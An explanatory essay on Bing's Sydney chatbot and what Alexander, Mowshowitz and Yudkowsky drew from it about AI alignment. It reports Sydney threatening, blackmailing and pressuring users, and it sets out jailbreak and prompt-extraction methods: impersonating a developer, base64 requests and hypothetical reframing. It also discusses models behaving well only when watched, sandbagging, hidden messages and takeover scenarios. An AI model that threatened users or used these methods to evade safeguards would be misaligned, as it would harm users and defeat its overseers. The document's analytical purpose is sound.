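# Yudkowsky, Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander on Bing's Sydney as a warning about AI alignment

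## What Sydney did, and who drew lessons from it

Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chat mode of its search engine, Bing, and the name the chatbot gave itself in many conversations in early 2023. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing to a limited group of users. The chat mode ran on a language model from OpenAI and could search the web while it answered. Within a week users were posting conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or insisted on things that were plainly false. Soon afterwards a newspaper columnist published a conversation in which it said it loved him. Although nobody came to harm, the episode became a standard example in debates about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

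Three writers who already worried about that problem drew lessons from it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, where AI is one subject among many. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes long roundups of AI news. The first was about Sydney, and the series has since passed *AI #132*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and has argued for about two decades that AI much smarter than people would probably be a catastrophe. Readers associate all three with the inability claim, which is that AI companies have no reliable way to control their models. MIRI used a version of this claim as the title of a paper, *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*.

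Alexander had put the claim into a title too, but before Sydney and about a different product. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in December Alexander (2022) wrote about how easily users got it to break its own rules, under a title that ends with "AI Companies Cannot Control Their AIs". Bing's chat mode appeared two months later. The first press reports came in mid-February, among them Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*, on the 14th. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) collected the strangest screenshots in *Bing* a day later. Mowshowitz (2023) went through the whole affair in *AI #1* later that month. Alexander commented on Bing on 1 March, in only a few sentences of *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), a post about an OpenAI policy statement.

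### From base model to assistant

A chatbot of this kind starts as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The base model has no settled character and continues whatever kind of text it is given, whether that is a recipe or a quarrel between two strangers on a forum.

To turn this into an assistant, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves, such as dialogues in which one party asks and the other answers helpfully. A further step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. OpenAI had used RLHF on ChatGPT. Developers don't have to list every bad answer in advance because, as Alexander explained, a model penalized for one offensive sentence also becomes less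 likely to produce similar ones. They have to test how far this carries over to situations nobody rated.

Developers can also steer a model with less effort by placing written instructions before the user's first message, which the model treats as part of the text it has to continue. Bing's long set of instructions told the chatbot to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" and not to disclose the name Sydney. Willison suspected from this document that Microsoft had relied on instructions where OpenAI had used RLHF, and Alexander later guessed that Microsoft had skipped fine-tuning. This is the neglect explanation, that Sydney misbehaved because Microsoft left out existing safety training.

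A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it not to do. A popular one for ChatGPT was called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". Jailbreaks matter to Sydney's case because only some users were trying to jailbreak it, and a failure that takes an hour of coaxing is different evidence from one that follows a question about cinema times.

"Misalignment" has a weak and a strong sense, and people who argued about Sydney often shifted between them. In the weak sense, a system behaves in ways its developer did not want, while in the strong sense it pursues goals its developer did not want. Sydney was clearly misaligned in the weak sense, since it insulted users and Microsoft did not intend that. The strong sense is much harder to establish from a transcript, because a model that continues text can produce "I want to be free" either because it has such a goal or because that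 sentence was a likely continuation of the conversation.

### Four conversations

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, tricked the chatbot into printing its instructions by claiming to be an OpenAI developer working on its configuration and asking for the full Sydney document. The instructions included one to keep them confidential. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, had extracted much the same text a day earlier, and Microsoft later confirmed that it was genuine. Von Hagen posted the rules on Twitter. Five days later, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*, he asked Bing what it knew about him. Bing listed personal details from the web, complimented him, and then called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality".

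In another version of the question, which Willison reproduced, von Hagen asked whether protecting the rules from him was more important than not harming him. Bing put the rules first, told him "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. Von Hagen had supplied the dilemma himself, and much of the answer restates the safety section of the leaked rules, including the instructions to add a disclaimer, summarize the search results harmlessly, and offer a similar but harmless task. Tangermann acknowledged the provocation in the headline of *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, but it was modest. The reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the rules reserve for the start of a conversation, so the hostility followed a single loaded question and whatever the search had turned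 up about the leak, without a long argument beforehand.

The second user, Curious_Evolver on Reddit, did nothing to provoke the chatbot. On 12 February they asked where Avatar was showing and explained that they meant the new film, *The Way of Water*. The chatbot answered that the film was not out yet, as its release date was 16 December 2022. When asked for today's date, it correctly gave a date in February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. It then told the user, "You have not been a good user", and ended by demanding an apology, with a button the user could click to make it.

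Willison thought the screenshots were not a prank, because they were consistent with other examples and the account's history looked ordinary. His view is reasonable but unproven. If the screenshots are genuine, this conversation is the best evidence of the four for how the product behaved in normal use, since the user had corrected a factual error and stayed polite about it. The model's mistake about the date is easy to understand, because its training text ended in 2021 and its instructions included a warning that its knowledge might be out of date. The quarrel that followed needs more explanation. A base model might well continue a dispute, but good assistant training should have made an apology more likely.

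Seth Lazar, then a professor of philosophy at the Australian National University, posted a screen recording in which the chatbot wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" and similar threats before the message vanished. In a later post, Lazar (2023) showed what he described as a threat to kill him for exposing the chatbot's plans to Kevin Roose, the columnist to whom it had declared its love. Lazar did not say in his captions what he had typed to get either message, so it is unclear how far he had pushed the chatbot. The mention of Roose suggests that he was testing it on purpose by the second occasion. The first message's disappearance suggests that a separate filter checked messages after they had begun to appear on the screen. If so, Microsoft had foreseen some output of this kind but caught it late. Lazar worried that people would use such systems to manipulate others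 on a mass scale, and did not take the threats as a sign of runaway AI.

Roose, of The New York Times, had the longest conversation with the chatbot, and it became the best-known one. He told The Ringer (2023) that he started because he had seen screenshots of other people testing the chatbot's limits. He talked to it for two hours on the evening of 14 February, and two days later he published *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) with the full transcript, so readers can check which of them introduced each topic.

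Little happens in the first fourteen messages. The chatbot declines to show its rules and says it is content with them. In the fifteenth, Roose brings up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people hide and repress, and asks what the chatbot's is like. It answers that it may not have one and is "just a chat mode". He asks it to imagine one anyway and to "be as unfiltered as possible". Only then does it produce the widely quoted lines about being tired of its rules and wanting to be free, powerful and alive, after a disclaimer that this is an experiment and not its real self. Asked what destructive acts the shadow self might enjoy, it begins a list, which the filter deletes. Roose then rephrases the question as a pure hypothetical that breaks no rules, and gets the list, which includes hacking and disinformation. Mowshowitz correctly called this step a jailbreak.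 The chatbot also asked several times to change the subject, but Roose kept going. An essay in the AI Incident Database likens the whole conversation to improvised theatre, where each actor accepts the partner's premise and builds on it, a description that fits the first hour very well.

It fits the second hour less well. After more than forty messages, Roose wrote that he trusted and liked the chatbot. It offered to tell him a secret, and when he accepted, it said that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. He had invited intimacy, but he had not asked for this, and he replied that he was happily married. He tried to change the subject four times, to the chatbot's new responsibilities, to anything else, to films and to programming languages, and each time it came back to love. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him a page of sensible advice, then a few lines later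 wrote again that it wanted him to love it. Roose had drawn out the dark fantasies deliberately, but the chatbot kept declaring its love against his stated wishes, a difference that is lost in articles that quote both as the same kind of evidence.

### Microsoft's explanation and its limits

Microsoft responded publicly on 15 February, the day before Roose's column appeared. *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023) was mostly positive, reporting that about 71 per cent of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. But it acknowledged that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". Microsoft said that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the tone of the person writing to it. The company added that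 this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right about the lab, but Microsoft had also tested earlier versions on the public. In November 2022, a user using the name Deepa Gupta had complained on the company's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney that was rude and grandiose in much the same way.

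On 17 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* (2023) announced a limit of five turns per chat and fifty per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. This helps because the model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, so a quarrel or a love scene makes more of the same likely until the conversation is cleared. Many users were annoyed to lose the longer chats. The company soon raised the limits to six turns per chat and sixty chats a day, as Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported, and promised to raise them further.

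Microsoft's account fits Roose's conversation almost exactly, since the shadow self comes up at message fifteen and the chatbot's tone does follow his. It fits the other cases less well. Willison quoted about a dozen messages from the Avatar user, and the replies turn hostile at around the eighth. He was quoting highlights, so the true number may be somewhat higher, but the user's tone was friendly and the chatbot's was not, so it was not mirroring the user. Von Hagen needed only one message. A five-turn cap would have ended the Avatar dispute before the insults began and Roose's conversation ten messages before the shadow self came up, but it would not have affected von Hagen's question. A cap also leaves the model unchanged, so anyone who got past it would still have received the same kinds of reply.

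## Scott Alexander's argument, before and after Sydney

Alexander's December 2022 post is about ChatGPT, not Bing. OpenAI had worked hard, mainly through RLHF, to keep ChatGPT from giving offensive or dangerous answers, but users got them anyway. Alexander took this as a sign of how little control RLHF gives. He argued that RLHF works poorly, that it can reward the wrong behaviour even when it works, and that a clever enough AI could defeat it by behaving well only while people were watching.

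### Strange failures

Some of the jailbreaks were nothing like the tricks that work on people. ChatGPT refused to explain how to hotwire a car when asked in plain English, but it complied when a user wrote the request in base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. A line imitating a computer's command prompt got it to write stories about Hitler. Alexander concluded that RLHF had pressed something alien into a roughly human shape. A more cautious reading is that OpenAI's raters had mostly judged ordinary requests, and what the model learned from them did not carry over to odd ones.

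For years, people had told Alexander that an AI intelligent enough to cause trouble would also understand what its makers wanted. He answered that understanding isn't enough. When users asked ChatGPT to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, it explained in Yudkowsky's voice why what it was doing was wrong, and then did it anyway. Alexander left the question open because he had heard rumours that more intelligent models did slightly better. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, later found some support for his doubt. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Developers' work on defences mattered much more. This helps Alexander's critics a little, since it means companies can gain some control through such work.

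### Redwood's 6,000 examples

To give a sense of how much work RLHF takes, Alexander cited a project by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, that he had described a month earlier in *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* (2022). Redwood wanted a language model to continue action stories without anyone getting hurt. One model, trained on fan fiction, proposed the next sentence. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely the sentence was to contain an injury and blocked it if the estimate was too high. Redwood then paid contractors to find violent passages that the classifier would let through, and trained the classifier on them.

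After about 6,000 such examples, contractors needed 26 minutes on average to find another, up from 13. Some very odd passages still got through. In one, a man "sat in his fireplace and let the flames lap at his flesh", and the classifier put the chance of violence at 0.1 per cent.

Alexander described this as halving the failure rate. He supposed that another 6,000 examples might halve it again, and that the rate might never reach zero. If a chatbot failed in one chat out of 100 (an invented figure), it would fail 10,000 times in a million chats. If every 6,000 corrections halved that number, getting the expected number of failures below one would take 14 halvings, or 84,000 corrections. OpenAI could afford that many, and it could stop much earlier for a chatbot that is sometimes rude. But Alexander was worried about systems for which a single failure would be a disaster. For those, even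 84,000 corrections would give a better than even chance of no failure in a million uses, but no guarantee.

Redwood's experiment supports this arithmetic less well than Alexander implied. The training halved the rate at which people trying to beat the classifier succeeded. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, also tested the classifier on about 100,000 ordinary story passages, 2,447 of which contained injuries. It missed two of those before it was trained on any of the contractors' examples, and two afterwards. So the training made attacks slower but had no measurable effect on ordinary use, where failures were already rare. The million chats above would follow the halving pattern only if every user were an attacker.

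Redwood's project did not use RLHF, although Alexander wrote that it did. The contractors' examples changed the classifier, not the story-writing model, so Redwood's system was more like the filter that deleted some of Bing's messages than like the training OpenAI gave ChatGPT. Besides the 6,000 examples, the classifier learned from about 12,500 paraphrases written by another language model. Nobody has tested whether each further halving would take the same amount of data. Redwood did only a few rounds, and thought that more rounds or better examples might have helped. Ziegler and colleagues found that contractors tended to send in borderline cases, while the researchers could still find more blatant ones. The experiment does show that a classifier can do very well on ordinary material and still fail when somebody spends half an hour trying to break it, which was Alexander's main point about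 ChatGPT.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

Even when RLHF works, it teaches a model to do what raters like. OpenAI had not published its instructions to the raters, so Alexander guessed that they were told to reward answers that were helpful and authoritative, true, and inoffensive. These aims can conflict. When ChatGPT didn't know an answer, it made one up, because that sounds more helpful. Asked whether men are taller than women on average, it gave a false but inoffensive answer. Penalizing unhelpful answers makes false ones more likely, and penalizing false answers makes offensive ones more likely, so careless training could cycle a model through these faults. Alexander accepted that OpenAI might get the balance right, since some people manage to be helpful, honest and polite.

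This objection explains little about Sydney. In the Avatar dispute, Bing was unhelpful, wrong and rude at once, so it had not given up one of the three aims for another.

Alexander's remaining objection was about future AIs. A model that understood how RLHF worked, and did not want to change, could behave well until nobody was checking. Alexander thought ChatGPT was far too stupid for that and would misbehave whether or not anyone was checking. The scenario he described is misalignment in the strong sense, and neither ChatGPT's jailbreaks nor Sydney's threats are evidence for it. Sydney made its threats to people who were posting screenshots. AISI reported in 2025 that models could sometimes tell a test from real use, and could deliberately do badly on a test when told to. These are some of the abilities that Alexander's scenario requires, but AISI had not caught a model deliberately doing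 badly unprompted, so there was no sign of the motive.

### Does a jailbreak count as losing control?

Alexander treated the ChatGPT examples as failures by OpenAI to control its own model, even though a jailbroken model that writes a racist sentence is doing what its user asked. OpenAI wanted a chatbot that journalists could not trick, and very able people had failed to build one using the best techniques they knew. Even if nobody much minds racist sentences or advice on hotwiring cars, he argued, the same companies will want to control later systems that run something important.

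As an argument about control this seems right, because the user got their way against the company's wishes. It doesn't show that the model wanted anything, but Alexander's argument didn't depend on that. He said he would have worried less if OpenAI had a better technique in reserve for smarter systems, and that the people he had asked freely admitted they had none. OpenAI also said publicly in 2023, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than people. That statement is about future systems and doesn't establish how well the techniques work on present ones.

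OpenAI could also have tried an alternative to RLHF, such as removing unwanted material from the training text so that the model never learned it. This would require sorting an enormous amount of text. AISI described early evidence that leaving out certain harmful sources can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones, but it was unsure how well this would work in practice. The approach looks more promising for preventing instructions on car theft than for preventing insults, since a model can learn to quarrel from almost any collection of human conversation.

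Alexander expected OpenAI to get over its public-relations problem, and said he regretted that. Users were finding thousands of jailbreaks for free, and OpenAI could train the model against each of them. OpenAI still works partly this way, and in 2026 it described checking GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Alexander thought that within months or years safeguards might reach the usual level of computer security, where an intelligence agency and a few obsessives can break in and everybody else uses the product as intended. He was about right for the best-defended subjects. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get past one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. But they got past the safeguards of every system they had tested.

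Alexander regretted that OpenAI's current method was likely to succeed, because the company would have no reason to look for a better one until that method began to fail. He hoped that the first serious failures would be small and that companies would take notice.

### ExxonMobil and the fire alarm

In early 2023 OpenAI published a statement about its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at about the human level. Alexander's response in Astral Codex Ten on 1 March begins with an imaginary statement from ExxonMobil. In it, the company says it has listened to environmentalists and promises to do everything they want once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be pleased, then wonder why the company puts the threat in the future and whether it would carry on as usual until then. Alexander felt the same way about OpenAI, which promised great care later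 but showed no regret about its past and no intention to slow down now.

He found the promise more believable from OpenAI than from an oil company. Every half-degree of warming does some damage, but AI may do very little harm until it reaches a dangerous level, so one could argue for building harmless chatbots now and worrying later. The people he called "doomers" would answer that harmless chatbots "burn timeline" by speeding up the field, which leaves alignment researchers less time before dangerous systems arrive.

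Here he referred to Sydney's behaviour without naming the chatbot. He wrote that recent AIs had lied to users, threatened them and tried to seduce them, and that the companies admitted they could not really control their systems. He therefore thought it urgent to solve that problem before superintelligence arrived. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031, which would cut the time left from twenty years to eight. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but any shift in that direction would help his case.

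OpenAI defended its releases by arguing that putting out weaker systems first gives society time to adapt. Alexander pointed out that this would require OpenAI to wait after each release until people had adapted. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch Bing in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. So he tried to work out better arguments for the company. A responsible company might race now to build a lead, which would let it slow down later, when researchers would have more dangerous systems to study. Or researchers might make the easy software improvements now, so that later progress would depend on buying more computers, which is slow and hard to hide.

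The last argument he considered was the fire alarm argument. Bing's chatbot had tried to blackmail users, he wrote, but nobody was harmed and everyone laughed it off. At some point a stronger AI might do something frightening, perhaps kill a few people with a drone, and governments and researchers would then respond together. They would have a much better chance if this happened five years before a dangerous superintelligence than five months before. If racing now lengthens that interval, it could be the safer choice.

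In Alexander's argument, Sydney was too mild to alarm people, though Mowshowitz had some hope that it would serve as a public warning. Alexander also overstated what Sydney did, at least judging by Lazar's recording, in which the chatbot wrote that it could blackmail him.

Alexander doubted all three arguments for racing. Companies had not been able to keep their leads. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and within months of OpenAI's advances several competitors had similar models. The alignment researchers he talked to already had more than enough to study in existing systems. The plan also relied on companies behaving responsibly once the stakes rose, and on governments handling a crisis well when they might ignore it or make it worse. That last doubt is the most damaging to the fire alarm argument, because more time after the alarm doesn't help if nobody acts.

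### His guess about Microsoft

Near the end of the March post, Alexander offered what he called "total guesswork" about what led to OpenAI's statement. In his account, Microsoft asked OpenAI for an impressive AI, and OpenAI, assuming that Microsoft was competent, gave it a rough draft of GPT-4. Microsoft then skipped fine-tuning and other steps that OpenAI would have taken. Sydney's threats to users embarrassed OpenAI, some alignment researchers chose that moment to approach it with proposals, and it listened. Alexander gave no evidence about Microsoft's training, and told the story mainly because it made him more hopeful about OpenAI.

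The guess is about something one company failed to do, so it fits awkwardly with the title of his December post, which is about what leading AI companies cannot do. If the guess is right, Sydney is poor evidence that companies cannot control their AIs, and a poor reason to want more years of alignment research, since the remedy already existed. Yet earlier in the March post he listed Sydney's behaviour beside the companies' admission that they lacked control, as if the two belonged together. He did not comment on the tension.

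Alexander's December argument can hold even if Bing was not fully trained, because it rested on ChatGPT, which OpenAI had tried hard to keep from giving unwanted answers that users still obtained. He also allowed that RLHF might eventually work well enough for nearly everyone except determined attackers. On that view, a fully trained Bing would probably have apologized to the Avatar user for getting the year wrong, but someone as persistent as Roose might still have talked it into expressing a shadow self.

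## What Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky concluded from Sydney

Alexander wrote a few sentences about Bing, while Mowshowitz wrote thousands of words. Mowshowitz was alarmed, although he did not believe that the chatbot had meant its threats or had really fallen in love. Yudkowsky made short, infrequent remarks about Bing, mostly about the people who released it.

### Answering the prompt

Mowshowitz headed his account of Roose's conversation "New York Times Reporter Lies and Manipulates Source, Gets the Story". In his reading, Roose treated the chatbot as reporters treat a reluctant source. When it called him pushy and asked to end the conversation, he asked gentle questions to rebuild its trust, then returned to what he wanted. The chatbot mostly gave whatever reply the last prompt made likely, and anyone asked to imagine their shadow self can be expected to say something dark. When Roose asked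 for the names of junior employees who had worked on the project, it gave him Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee. It had almost certainly made them up, since Alice, Bob and Carol are the stock characters of cryptography textbooks.

This reading, like the comparison with improvised theatre, leaves much of the second hour unexplained. Mowshowitz said little about why the chatbot kept returning to the subject of love.

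Mowshowitz also rejected Bloomberg's description of the chatbot as behaving like a psychopath. He argued that conscience and empathy evolved in humans for particular reasons, and that nobody should expect to find them in a language model. He relayed the alignment researcher John Wentworth's view that most of the examples were probably not misalignment. A week later, in *AI #2*, he repeated another commentator's point that there are models that predict angry replies but none that are angry.

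As a prospective user, Mowshowitz hardly minded the outbursts, since he could always restart the chat, but he minded the false statements much more. He cited a test in which 7 of Bing's 15 answers about recent news contained errors, which meant users would have to check everything it told them.

He considered a less dramatic test of Microsoft's control, which was whether users could get Bing to produce racist text, and they could. Companies work hard to prevent such text because it leads to hostile articles and can get a project cancelled. This is better evidence about control than the threat to von Hagen, because Microsoft clearly wanted to prevent racist text and had a strong reason to do so. Like Alexander's ChatGPT examples, though, it depended on users who were trying to elicit the behavior.

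### The race with Google

Mowshowitz wanted to know why Microsoft, a large and normally careful company, released Bing's chat mode only ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. He thought that Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, was probably right that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned an early GPT-4, without RLHF, to get ahead of Google's chatbot. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said in an interview that he was "most excited about starting a new race". Nadella had also said that the way to deal with runaway AI was to make sure it never ran away, which Mowshowitz included in his list of bad arguments in *AI #3*.

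Later reporting supports the idea that the release was rushed. A comment under *Bing chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the post from which Mowshowitz took many of his examples, cites The Wall Street Journal. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the system needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses".

Haste only partly excuses Microsoft, however. In *AI #2*, Mowshowitz noted that Microsoft had apparently tested some form of Sydney in other markets for a year. He thought that the newer model had probably changed its behaviour greatly, but the complaint on Microsoft's support forum in November described much the same problems, and the company had failed to notice. He partly accepted the defence that nobody could have found the problems in a lab, since no hired team can match the whole internet, but he still thought that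 Microsoft could have tested Bing far better.

Mowshowitz was frightened that all this had happened over a search engine. People who worried about AI had warned for years that competing companies would neglect safety, and now two of the largest companies in the world were rushing out products even though the stakes were much lower than they would be with AGI. He saw no reason to expect them to be more patient later. He put much of the blame on Elon Musk, who he thought had started the race by helping to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

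He hoped that bad publicity would discourage other companies from releasing untested systems, especially if it hurt their share prices. But by his own figures, Microsoft's shares fell only about 5 per cent, from 272 dollars on 14 February to 258 on the 17th, and were still up 11 per cent for the month. Google's had lost about 10 per cent after a demonstration that contained a mistake, so investors seem to have reacted more strongly to a wrong answer than to a chatbot that threatened people.

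Yudkowsky would have worried less about the race if the companies had understood what they were building. He called current models "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning enormous tables of numbers that nobody can interpret. Developers can train a model until people like its answers, but they can't look inside to see whether it works the way they hope. Like Alexander, he expected RLHF to fail with a sufficiently intelligent system. On the account Mowshowitz favoured, Sydney had never gone through RLHF, so it is no evidence for that prediction.

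### Could Sydney be a useful warning?

Under the heading "Hopium Floats" (hopium is slang for unfounded hope), Mowshowitz asked whether Sydney could be the best case. He had expected AIs to seem obedient until they were powerful enough to take control, when it would be too late to stop them. Bing had instead alarmed ordinary people while it was still nearly harmless. Even if it had somehow started to hunt down its users, Microsoft could have switched it off.

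If things went very well, developers would learn from the episode how hard their systems are to predict and control. They might then adopt a security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail before an opponent finds them. Some of the people who were now worried might also learn enough to work on the harder problems.

He gave nearly as much space to the ways it could go badly. ChatGPT and Bing had drawn a lot of money into AI and intensified the race, which he called "deeply horrendous". Companies might also add precautions that stopped their models from sounding alarming without making them safer, which would make later warnings harder to see. Or people might mainly remember that Microsoft had done something reckless and got a lot of attention for it. He concluded that a backlash was better than none, and that explaining the actual danger would be better still.

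I think the worry about precautions is the most serious, because it makes later good behaviour hard to interpret. If a chatbot stops talking about freedom after more training, it may have improved, or it may only have learned to avoid the subject. Nobody can tell which from the transcripts. Microsoft's five-turn limit was a crude precaution of this kind.

### A chatbot that reads about itself

Unlike ChatGPT at the time, Bing could search the web and add what it found to the text it was continuing. Users and journalists were posting many stories about Sydney online. If somebody asked Bing about Sydney, it might retrieve a page about a chatbot that threatens people, and the most likely continuation was more threats. The user would post the result, and a later search would find that too. Mowshowitz thought that this feedback loop was probably real, and that future AIs could pick up the character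 in a similar way.

Bing did react to what it read about itself. It dismissed one article about its behaviour as a hoax. It complained to an Associated Press reporter about earlier coverage, then compared the reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking them to a 1990s murder. But the loop cannot have started the trouble, because the Avatar user asked about cinema times on 12 February, before the first press reports, and the complaint on Microsoft's forum was three months older. At most, the loop made things worse, mainly for people who asked Bing about itself.

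In *AI #3*, Mowshowitz turned to a different explanation for Sydney's hostility, which he considered by far the best he had seen. Cleo Nardo had proposed it on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started, and called it the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games. In Nardo's account, a model must infer what sort of character is speaking in order to continue a conversation. A polite assistant may be sincere or, as in many stories, a villain in disguise. A single vicious answer rules out the sincere assistant. Later polite answers don't rule out the villain, who may be pretending, so a chatbot that has turned hostile once tends to stay hostile.

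The Avatar dispute followed this pattern. But the argument applies equally to ChatGPT, which seldom became hostile to people who asked ordinary questions. Something else must explain why Bing turned hostile so easily, and missing training is the obvious candidate. Mowshowitz emphasized the opposite implication, that RLHF would only teach the villain to hide better. He cited experiments in which larger models, and models with more RLHF, more often expressed a wish to avoid shutdown. Yet he had pointed out in *AI #1*, about similar research, that expressing such a wish is very different from wanting anything.

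He also told a story in which a system much like Bing takes control of the future without wanting to. An AI search engine becomes the main way people find information. It has learned from its training text to be friendly to people who are friendly to it, so those who praise it online get kinder search results and more visitors to their websites. Others notice and start to flatter it too, and eventually the flatterers become a social movement that shuns its critics. When asked, the search engine says that it should have more computing power and that nobody should be allowed to modify it, because a character in its position would probably say so. Its followers then try to make both happen.

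Mowshowitz gave this story, and anything like it, very little probability. He told it to show that people could hand over power to a system that only predicts text. One small part of it had already happened. He quoted somebody who was reluctant to criticize Bing in public for fear of making it angry, and who remained anxious despite knowing that this was irrational. The rest would require a great many people to act on the same fear, and Microsoft or its successors to let them.

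### Yudkowsky on the people who released it

*Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a LessWrong post from February 2023, reproduces a joke that Yudkowsky had made about Bing. In the joke, effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, tell him not to be ridiculous. They say that if AIs ever show signs of agency or self-awareness, or might see humans as threats, their sensible makers won't connect them to the internet. The response, attributed to reality, is "lol this would make a great search engine".

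The joke works even if Sydney was not self-aware, because the old assurance was that developers would be cautious at the first signs, and Microsoft had not been. Still, Bing's connection to the internet was fairly limited. It may have read only Microsoft's stored copy of the web, and it had no direct way to post anything. One commenter under the same post pointed out that users were posting its words for it, and tested whether it could leave hidden messages this way by telling it to hide the word "potato" in a paragraph about aeroplanes. Bing failed the test. It wrote five sentences beginning with A, T, T, T and T, and insisted that these spelled "potato" backwards.

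Yudkowsky returned to internet access in September 2025, when Sam Harris interviewed him and Nate Soares about their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Making Sense's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025). Harris asked Yudkowsky whether he was surprised that companies had released their systems to millions of people so quickly. Yudkowsky said that people used to tell him they would keep a dangerous AI in a fortress on the moon. He couldn't prove that future companies would be careless, so he argued instead that even careful ones would fail, because an AI could manipulate the people who talked to it. In reality, he said, "the future companies are just careless". They now train AIs on machines connected to the internet before anybody has tested whether the AIs are safe.

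He was surprised, though, that people could defeat a computer's security with confusing English sentences, as Captain Kirk does in Star Trek. As late as 2015 he would have laughed at the idea. Mowshowitz had made the Star Trek comparison in 2023, after Roose got past the filter by asking Bing to repeat an answer without breaking any rules.

In the Making Sense interview, the speaker who discussed Sydney was probably Soares, since the programme's notes credit another line of the same answer to him. He said that the chatbot had thought it was in love with a reporter, had tried to break up the reporter's marriage and had attempted blackmail. He added that Microsoft's engineers could not fix this by finding a line of code instructing it to blackmail reporters, because nobody had written one. This is true and helps explain why training can produce behaviour that nobody asked for. But he ran separate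 incidents together, since the known blackmail message went to Lazar, not the reporter, and like Alexander he overstated its contents. Engineers also had other ways to change the chatbot's behaviour, including fine-tuning, which the guests went on to explain.

Yudkowsky did not consider chatbots of this generation dangerous in themselves. In *Full Transcript: Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Bankless podcast*, a February 2023 interview, the hosts asked how worried people should be about ChatGPT. He answered "Zero", because he thought it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong. He feared a later system that could help build its successors and would soon outsmart everybody. Such an AI "doesn't announce itself", he said, and people would not know there was a fight. Sydney looked very little like the disaster he expected, because it revealed itself to anyone who asked.

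Bing had only written about hacking, but by 2026 Yudkowsky had better examples of what can happen when companies connect AIs to the internet. In September, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) described agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and begun hacking other companies in July.

### The three-hour fix

In early March 2023, Yudkowsky asked that Bing stop claiming to be conscious. Mowshowitz supported the request. He was sure that Bing was not conscious, and suggested that a company unable to stop its chatbot from claiming to be conscious had not aligned it well enough to offer it to the public. He noted that ChatGPT did not make such claims without at least a little prompting. About three hours later, Microsoft had fixed the example.

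Mowshowitz said he was "unironically giddy". He didn't care much about this particular claim, but he was delighted that Microsoft could notice this kind of problem and respond so quickly. His delight was reasonable, particularly after he had criticized the company for missing months of warnings. The quick response is weaker evidence about alignment. Microsoft probably changed Bing's instructions or a filter, since three hours is hardly enough to retrain and test a large model. Mowshowitz treated the change as an answer to Yudkowsky, which seems likely from the timing but isn't certain.

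The fix also doesn't show what was going on inside the model. Yudkowsky and Soares gave a general reason for this in the Making Sense interview. Officials in imperial China had to write essays on Confucian ethics to win promotion, and the examination favoured people who knew what the examiners wanted to hear but did not reliably pick out good people. Similarly, a model can learn to give the approved answer about itself for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is true.

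### Where the three writers differ

Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky that people would get only one chance with an AI much smarter than themselves, but he was less certain that they would fail. In *AI #3* he wrote that he was "not as despairing as some others", though he put the risk of catastrophe from AGI at no less than ten times the 2 per cent estimated by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and said that Alexander did too. Yudkowsky left his Bankless hosts with the impression that humanity was about to build something that would destroy it, and that almost nothing could prevent this.

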